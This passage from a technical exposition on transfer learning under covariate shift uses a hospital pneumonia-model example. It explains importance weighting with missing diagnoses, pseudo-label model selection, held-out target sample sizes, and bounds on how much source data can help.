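If A knows every diagnosis, $D$ and $\pi(x)$ are always 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary importance weighting. In the example, a scanned patient with a score below 0.5 stands for ten such patients. If that score is also three times as common at B, the patient's weight is 30, so missing diagnoses worsen the problem of large weights.

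The formula requires four assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- Among source patients with the same recorded inputs, whether the diagnosis is known has nothing to do with what it is.
- Every kind of source patient has at least some minimum chance of a known diagnosis.
- The density ratio is bounded.

Ulichney and Coston point out that we can't use the data to test the first two assumptions directly, and can test the third only in part. The second assumption fails if doctors order scans for patients who look ill in ways that the X-ray and records don't show.

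Hospital A can also estimate target risk without weights. It can learn from its labelled cases how likely the model is to be wrong at each score, then average these predictions over B's X-rays. Ulichney and Coston combine the two approaches, using the weighted source cases to correct the predicted errors. In tests on the eICU database of electronic health records, their estimator tracked the true target risk more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The estimator evaluates one fixed model, so hospital A would have to run it once for each candidate.

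### Letting a model label the target cases

Wang avoids density ratios altogether by using part of the source data to make up labels for the target. The method is for kernel ridge regression, the penalised curve fitting described earlier. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled source cases at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit one candidate curve for each of a range of penalties. On the second half, fit a single labelling curve with a very small penalty.
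3. Use the labelling curve to predict an outcome for every unlabelled target input. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
4. Select the candidate with the smallest mean squared distance from the pseudo-labels.

A simulation shows why the target inputs matter. Five-sixths of the source inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and five-sixths of the target inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The true curve is the same for both. Wang fitted three curves to 250 source cases:

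| Penalty | Excess risk on the source | Excess risk on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

The middle penalty is best for the source, but its excess target risk is about 40% higher than that of the smallest penalty. Wang then used another 250 source cases and 500 unlabelled target inputs to select from a wider range of penalties. Where most target inputs lie, the selected curve fitted better than the one chosen by source validation. It was about as good as the one chosen with the true target values.

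### Why rough labels can be good enough

The labelling curve is deliberately too wiggly to be a good final model. It can still be good for comparing two candidates, because its random errors largely cancel over many inputs, although a consistent bias would not.

Suppose one candidate curve lies 0.2 above another at each of 10,000 target inputs, and we compare them by their mean squared errors on pseudo-labels. An error $e$ in a pseudo-label changes the difference between their squared errors at that input by $2\times0.2\times e$. If the errors are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, they typically change the average difference by only $0.4/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.004$. If every pseudo-label is instead too high by 0.1, the average difference changes by 0.04. The second set of labels has a mean squared error 100 times smaller, but it shifts the comparison ten times as much.

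The errors of a fitted curve are not independent, since a wiggle affects all the inputs near it. Wang allows for this in a theorem about any finite set of $k$ fixed candidates, whether or not they come from ridge regression. Let $L(g)$ be the root mean squared distance between a curve $g$ and the truth at the $n_0$ target inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected curve $\hat g$ satisfies

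$$L(\hat g)\;\le\;\min_{j\le k}L(g_j)+2B+cV\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_0}} .$$

Here $B$ is the root mean squared bias of the pseudo-labels, $V$ measures the size of their random errors, and $c$ is a constant. $V$ is larger when errors at different inputs are correlated. More target inputs reduce the last term if $V$ stays about the same, but they don't reduce the bias. This is why the labelling curve has a small penalty, which lowers its bias but increases its random error.

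### How much the source data are worth

For kernel ridge regression, the excess target risk of the selected curve is at most that of the best candidate plus a term of order

$$\frac1{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}+\frac1{n_0},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of labelled target cases that the source sample is worth. Let $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ describe how much the source and target inputs vary in each direction (formally, they are the second-moment matrices of the inputs or of features computed from them). Then $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the largest $t\le n_P$ for which

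$$t\,\Sigma_Q\;\preceq\;n_P\,\Sigma_P+\mu^2 I .$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the left-hand side is no larger than the right-hand side in any direction, and $\mu^2$ is a constant that depends on the noise and on the size of the inputs and the true curve. For example, suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 in some direction at B but only 0.01 at A. With 10,000 source cases and $\mu^2=1$, the condition in that direction becomes $t\le 10{,}000\times0.01+1=101$. So the source sample is worth at most 101 target cases, however well it covers the other directions.

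If the density ratio is bounded, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is at least $n_P/r_{\max}$, and no method can improve on the resulting rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Ma and colleagues obtained similar rates with a penalty that depends on $r_{\max}$, which is hard to estimate. Wang's method does not need $r_{\max}$ to reach these rates, though the theory still requires limits on the noise, the inputs and the size of the true curve.

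Wang's guarantee also covers some targets with an infinite density ratio. In one example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every target input is 0.5. The effective sample size is of order $\sqrt{n_P}$, or about 100 for 10,000 source cases.

Wang proves that no single penalty works well for every target under covariate shift. In the proof, the source inputs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the target inputs either have the same distribution or are all 0.5. For a suitable true curve, every fixed penalty does worse on at least one of these targets than the adaptive method's guaranteed rate, by a factor of order $n_P^{1/15}$. That factor grows slowly, from about 1.8 with 10,000 cases to 2.5 with a million, so its practical importance depends on the constants.

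Pseudo-labels can't reveal a change in the labelling rule, because a model trained at hospital A produces them. In the earlier example with two possible scores, such a model would label everyone who scores 0.8 as having pneumonia, whichever version of hospital B is real. Other label-free methods have limits too, as their mixed results in ODP-Bench showed.

### A held-out set of target cases

Labelled target cases remove the need for any assumption about the shift. For a rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its error rate on $n_Q$ independent target cases differs from $R_Q$ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n_Q\varepsilon^2}$. For $k$ candidates, the probability that any of the estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times as large. This is at most $\delta$ if

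$$n_Q\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10 candidates, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $\ln(400)/0.005$, or about 1,200 cases.

| Candidates | Cases for 0.10 | Cases for 0.05 | Cases for 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 960 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 1,200 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 13,200 |

The number of held-out cases needed grows only with the logarithm of $k$, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. It does not depend on the VC dimensions of the classes, provided the candidates are fixed before anyone looks at the held-out cases. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the candidate's true target risk, the candidate with the fewest held-out errors has a target risk within 0.10 of the lowest among the candidates.

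This also limits the excess target risk that comes from not knowing the transfer-best class. Suppose hospital A trains one model in each of $k$ classes, and each model meets its class's target bound $\phi(i)$. The model with the fewest errors on the held-out cases then has an excess target risk of at most $\min_i\phi(i)+2\varepsilon$. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and is not a published result. It doesn't contradict the earlier theorem that no adaptive procedure can always match an oracle, because that theorem's construction requires patients so rare at B that B's labelled cases will probably include none of them.

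### Choosing takes fewer cases than estimating

Picking the best model can take much less target data than estimating every model's risk precisely. In the worked example, the three rules have target risks of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.30 at hospital B. With 50 labelled cases from B, the 4-boundary rule, whose risk is 0.10, makes the fewest errors about 98% of the time. The risk estimates are rough, but the gap between the best rule and the other two is large enough that 50 cases usually identify it.

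Small differences are easier to measure when two models rarely disagree. Their errors can differ only on patients for whom they give different diagnoses. If they disagree on a share $\Delta$ of B's patients, the variance of the difference between their error rates is at most $\Delta/n_Q$. A normal approximation then gives the number of cases that measure this difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence:

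| Share of patients on whom the models disagree | Target cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19,200 |
| 10% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 770 |

Hospital B can run both models on the X-rays first and diagnose only the patients on whom they disagree, since the others can't affect the difference. In the last row, that is about 15 patients out of 770. Those 15 diagnoses show which model is better, but not how good either one is.

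### Keeping the source model unless the target data reject it

A small held-out sample can also lead hospital A to discard a very good source model by chance. Hanneke and colleagues guard against this with a target check that favours the source model. It requires two labelled samples from hospital B, each with $n_Q$ cases, and works as follows:

1. Obtain a source model $\hat h_P$ with the confidence-set rule described earlier.
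2. Apply the same rule to the first target sample to obtain a target model $\hat h_Q$.
3. Compare the two models' errors on the second target sample. Return $\hat h_P$ unless its error rate exceeds that of $\hat h_Q$ by more than the margin

$$M=\sqrt{\hat\Delta\,A_Q}+c\,A_Q,\qquad A_Q=\frac{\ln n_Q+\ln(1/\delta)}{n_Q}.$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the share of the second sample on which the models disagree, and $c$ is a constant. With high probability, the difference between the models' error rates is within the margin $M$ of the difference between their target risks.

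- If the source model is at least as good as the target model, its observed disadvantage is at most $M$, so the check keeps it.
- If the check keeps the source model, its target risk exceeds that of the target model by at most $2M$.

The returned model $\hat h$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathcal E_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;\min\big\{\mathcal E_Q(\hat h_P),\ \mathcal E_Q(\hat h_Q)+2M\big\}.$$

The first term contains no margin, so a small target sample can't make the result worse than the source model as long as the deviation bound holds.

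Because of this protection, the check can need many cases to reject a bad source model. Suppose $\hat h_P$ is the 19-boundary rule, with a target risk of 0.32, and $\hat h_Q$ matches the 4-boundary rule's target risk of 0.10. They disagree on 38% of B's patients. With $c=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 cases in the second sample, the margin is about 0.25, more than the true difference of 0.22, and the check rejects the source model only about a third of the time. With 200 cases, the margin falls to 0.17 and the check rejects it about 90% of the time. In this example, picking the model with fewer errors would almost always be right with 50 cases, but that method could discard a source model that is slightly better.

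### The better of two rates

Making the margin depend on how often two models disagree preserves the faster rates available when labels are less noisy. In that case, two good models rarely disagree, so the margin shrinks much faster than $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$.

To state the full guarantee, let $h^*_Q$ be a model with the lowest target risk in the hierarchy and $i_Q^*$ the index of the smallest class that contains one. Let $\beta_P$ be the source noise parameter in the source-optimal class, and $\beta_Q$ the smallest target noise parameter in any class from $i_Q^*$ upwards. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, Hanneke and colleagues prove that

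$$\mathcal E_Q(\hat h)\le\min\left\{\begin{array}{l}\mathcal E_Q(h^*_P)+C_0\,C_{i_P^*}\Big(\dfrac{d_{i_P^*}\ln(n_P/\delta_{i_P^*})}{n_P}\Big)^{1/((2-\beta_P)\rho_{i_P^*})}\\[3mm] C_0\Big(\dfrac{d_{i_Q^*}\ln(n_Q/\delta_{i_Q^*})}{n_Q}\Big)^{1/(2-\beta_Q)}\end{array}\right\}.$$

The first line is the source-only bound from earlier. The second is the rate for choosing a class from target data alone, and it depends on neither the source nor the transfer exponent. The procedure achieves the better of the two, and we don't need to know in advance which one that is. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the noise parameter of class $i_Q^*$ alone, which may be more favourable, could replace $\beta_Q$ in the second line.

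The table shows how many labelled target cases are needed before the second line becomes smaller than the first. The figures are for 10,000 source cases, a VC dimension of 10 for both classes, $\beta_P=1$ and a transfer exponent of 2. They leave out constants and logarithms.

| Permanent loss | Source-based bound | Target cases, $\beta_Q=0$ | Target cases, $\beta_Q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 10,000 | 320 |
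| 0.05 | 0.082 | 1,500 | 120 |
| 0.20 | 0.232 | 190 | 43 |

These sizes are for the first target sample, and the check requires a second sample of the same size. If the source-optimal model is also target-optimal and the target labels are noisy, hospital B would have to supply thousands of cases before its own data gave a better bound. If the permanent loss is large, a few hundred cases are enough.

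The check uses the target cases only to decide whether to use the source model, not to look for the transfer-best class. To look for a better class, hospital A would have to submit several models for comparison on held-out data.

### The value of target data for a fixed class

For a single fixed class, Hanneke and Kpotufe had already proved a bound of the same form in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. With VC dimension $d$ and no favourable assumption about the noise, it is

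$$\min\Big\{\mathcal E_Q(h^*_P)+\Big(\frac d{n_P}\Big)^{1/(2\rho)},\ \Big(\frac d{n_Q}\Big)^{1/2}\Big\},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. They also showed that no method can generally improve on this rate when the permanent loss is zero. The lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues described earlier extends this to cases with a permanent loss.

The bound is the smaller of the source part and the target part, so a small amount of target data may not improve it at all. If the source part is 0.10 and $d=10$, the target part becomes smaller only after 1,000 target cases, so collecting 100 or 500 would leave the bound unchanged. Fewer than 1,000 cases can still be useful for checking the source model, because hospital A doesn't know that the source part is 0.10.

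Hanneke and Kpotufe later replaced the conversion formula based on the transfer exponent with the weak modulus of transfer, which gives a more precise limit on how much the source data can help.

No separate check is needed when the source-optimal model is also target-optimal and both noise parameters are 1, because pooling the two samples and minimising the total training error already gives the adaptive rate. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that pooling can fail to achieve this rate when the source labels are noisier.

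Pooling is more dangerous when the labels conflict. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 60% chance of pneumonia at hospital B but 45% at hospital A, and the score is equally common at both. If B contributes 50 labelled cases and A contributes 1,000, the pooled chance is about 46%, so the best prediction for the pooled data is "healthy". Giving the two hospitals equal total weight would raise the chance to 52.5% and restore the right prediction for B. Chen and Feng point out that one weight can preserve the target's diagnosis for some patients and reverse it for others, because the strength of the conflict varies between patients.

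### When source data stop helping

Chen and Feng calculate, up to constant factors, how source and target cases combine in a simple setting. The inputs at both hospitals are spread evenly over a ball in at least two dimensions. A flat boundary through its centre separates patients more likely to be ill from those more likely to be healthy, and the chance of pneumonia changes gradually across it. The source boundary can be tilted slightly from the target boundary. As before, $s$ is the strength of the useful signal and $\tau$ is the largest possible tilt.

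With $n_P$ source cases and $n_Q$ target cases, the best possible worst-case excess target risk is of order

$$\Big[\,n_Q+\frac{n_P\,s^2}{1+n_P\,\tau^2}\,\Big]^{-1}.$$

As before, the fraction is the source sample's worth in target cases. Dividing it through by $n_P$ gives $s^2/(1/n_P+\tau^2)$. The term $1/n_P$ represents chance variation in the source sample and disappears as the sample grows. The term $\tau^2$ represents uncertainty about how the two hospitals are related, and source data can't reduce it. For $s=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the formula gives:

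| Source cases | Worth in target cases |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| unlimited | 100 |

The first 100 source cases therefore add as much to the effective total as all later ones together. If hospital B has 10 labelled cases, unlimited source data raise the effective total from 10 to 110 and reduce the error rate in the formula by a factor of 11. If B has 1,000 labelled cases, the total rises only to 1,100 and the rate falls by about 9%.

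The limit of 100 comes from geometry. If a boundary is off by a small angle $\theta$, it misclassifies a share of patients proportional to $\theta$. These patients are close to the true boundary, where both diagnoses are almost equally likely, so each mistake adds only an amount proportional to $\theta$ to the excess risk, and the total is proportional to $\theta^2$. A tilt of 0.1 causes an excess risk of order 0.01, which a learner with target data alone reaches after about 100 cases.

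Chen and Feng's lower bound applies to every learning method, so a better way of using the source data can't raise the limit. But the result depends on the model. In the regressions Wang studied, for example, an effective sample size can keep growing with the source sample because the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in the source and the target.

### A check that looks at the boundary

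Chen and Feng's adaptive method also uses target data to protect against a bad source, but it checks where the source-assisted model disagrees with the target data. It uses one part of the data to estimate the strength $s$ and suggest how much weight to give the source. It uses another part to train a support vector machine (a classifier whose boundary is chosen to have a wide margin) on the weighted cases. It then roughly estimates the target boundary from a separate target sample.

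Far from this rough boundary, the target data already show which diagnosis is more likely. If the source-assisted model disagrees with the target data there, the method rejects it and returns a model trained only on target cases. Close to the boundary, the method allows disagreement. This uncertain band has width of order $\sqrt{\ln(n_P+n_Q)/n_Q}$. By the same argument as for the tilt, mistakes inside it can add only about the square of that width to the excess risk.

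If the target fits the model, the excess risk is therefore at most of order $\ln(n_P+n_Q)/n_Q$, whatever the source. A useless or misleading source can raise hospital B's excess risk by at most a logarithmic factor compared with using its own data alone. If the source also fits the model, the nearly optimal rate mentioned earlier applies.

The proof requires a check at points on a very fine grid, and the number of points grows quickly with the dimension. Chen and Feng don't show that this check can be computed efficiently. In their experiments, they replaced it with a practical rule based on target validation.
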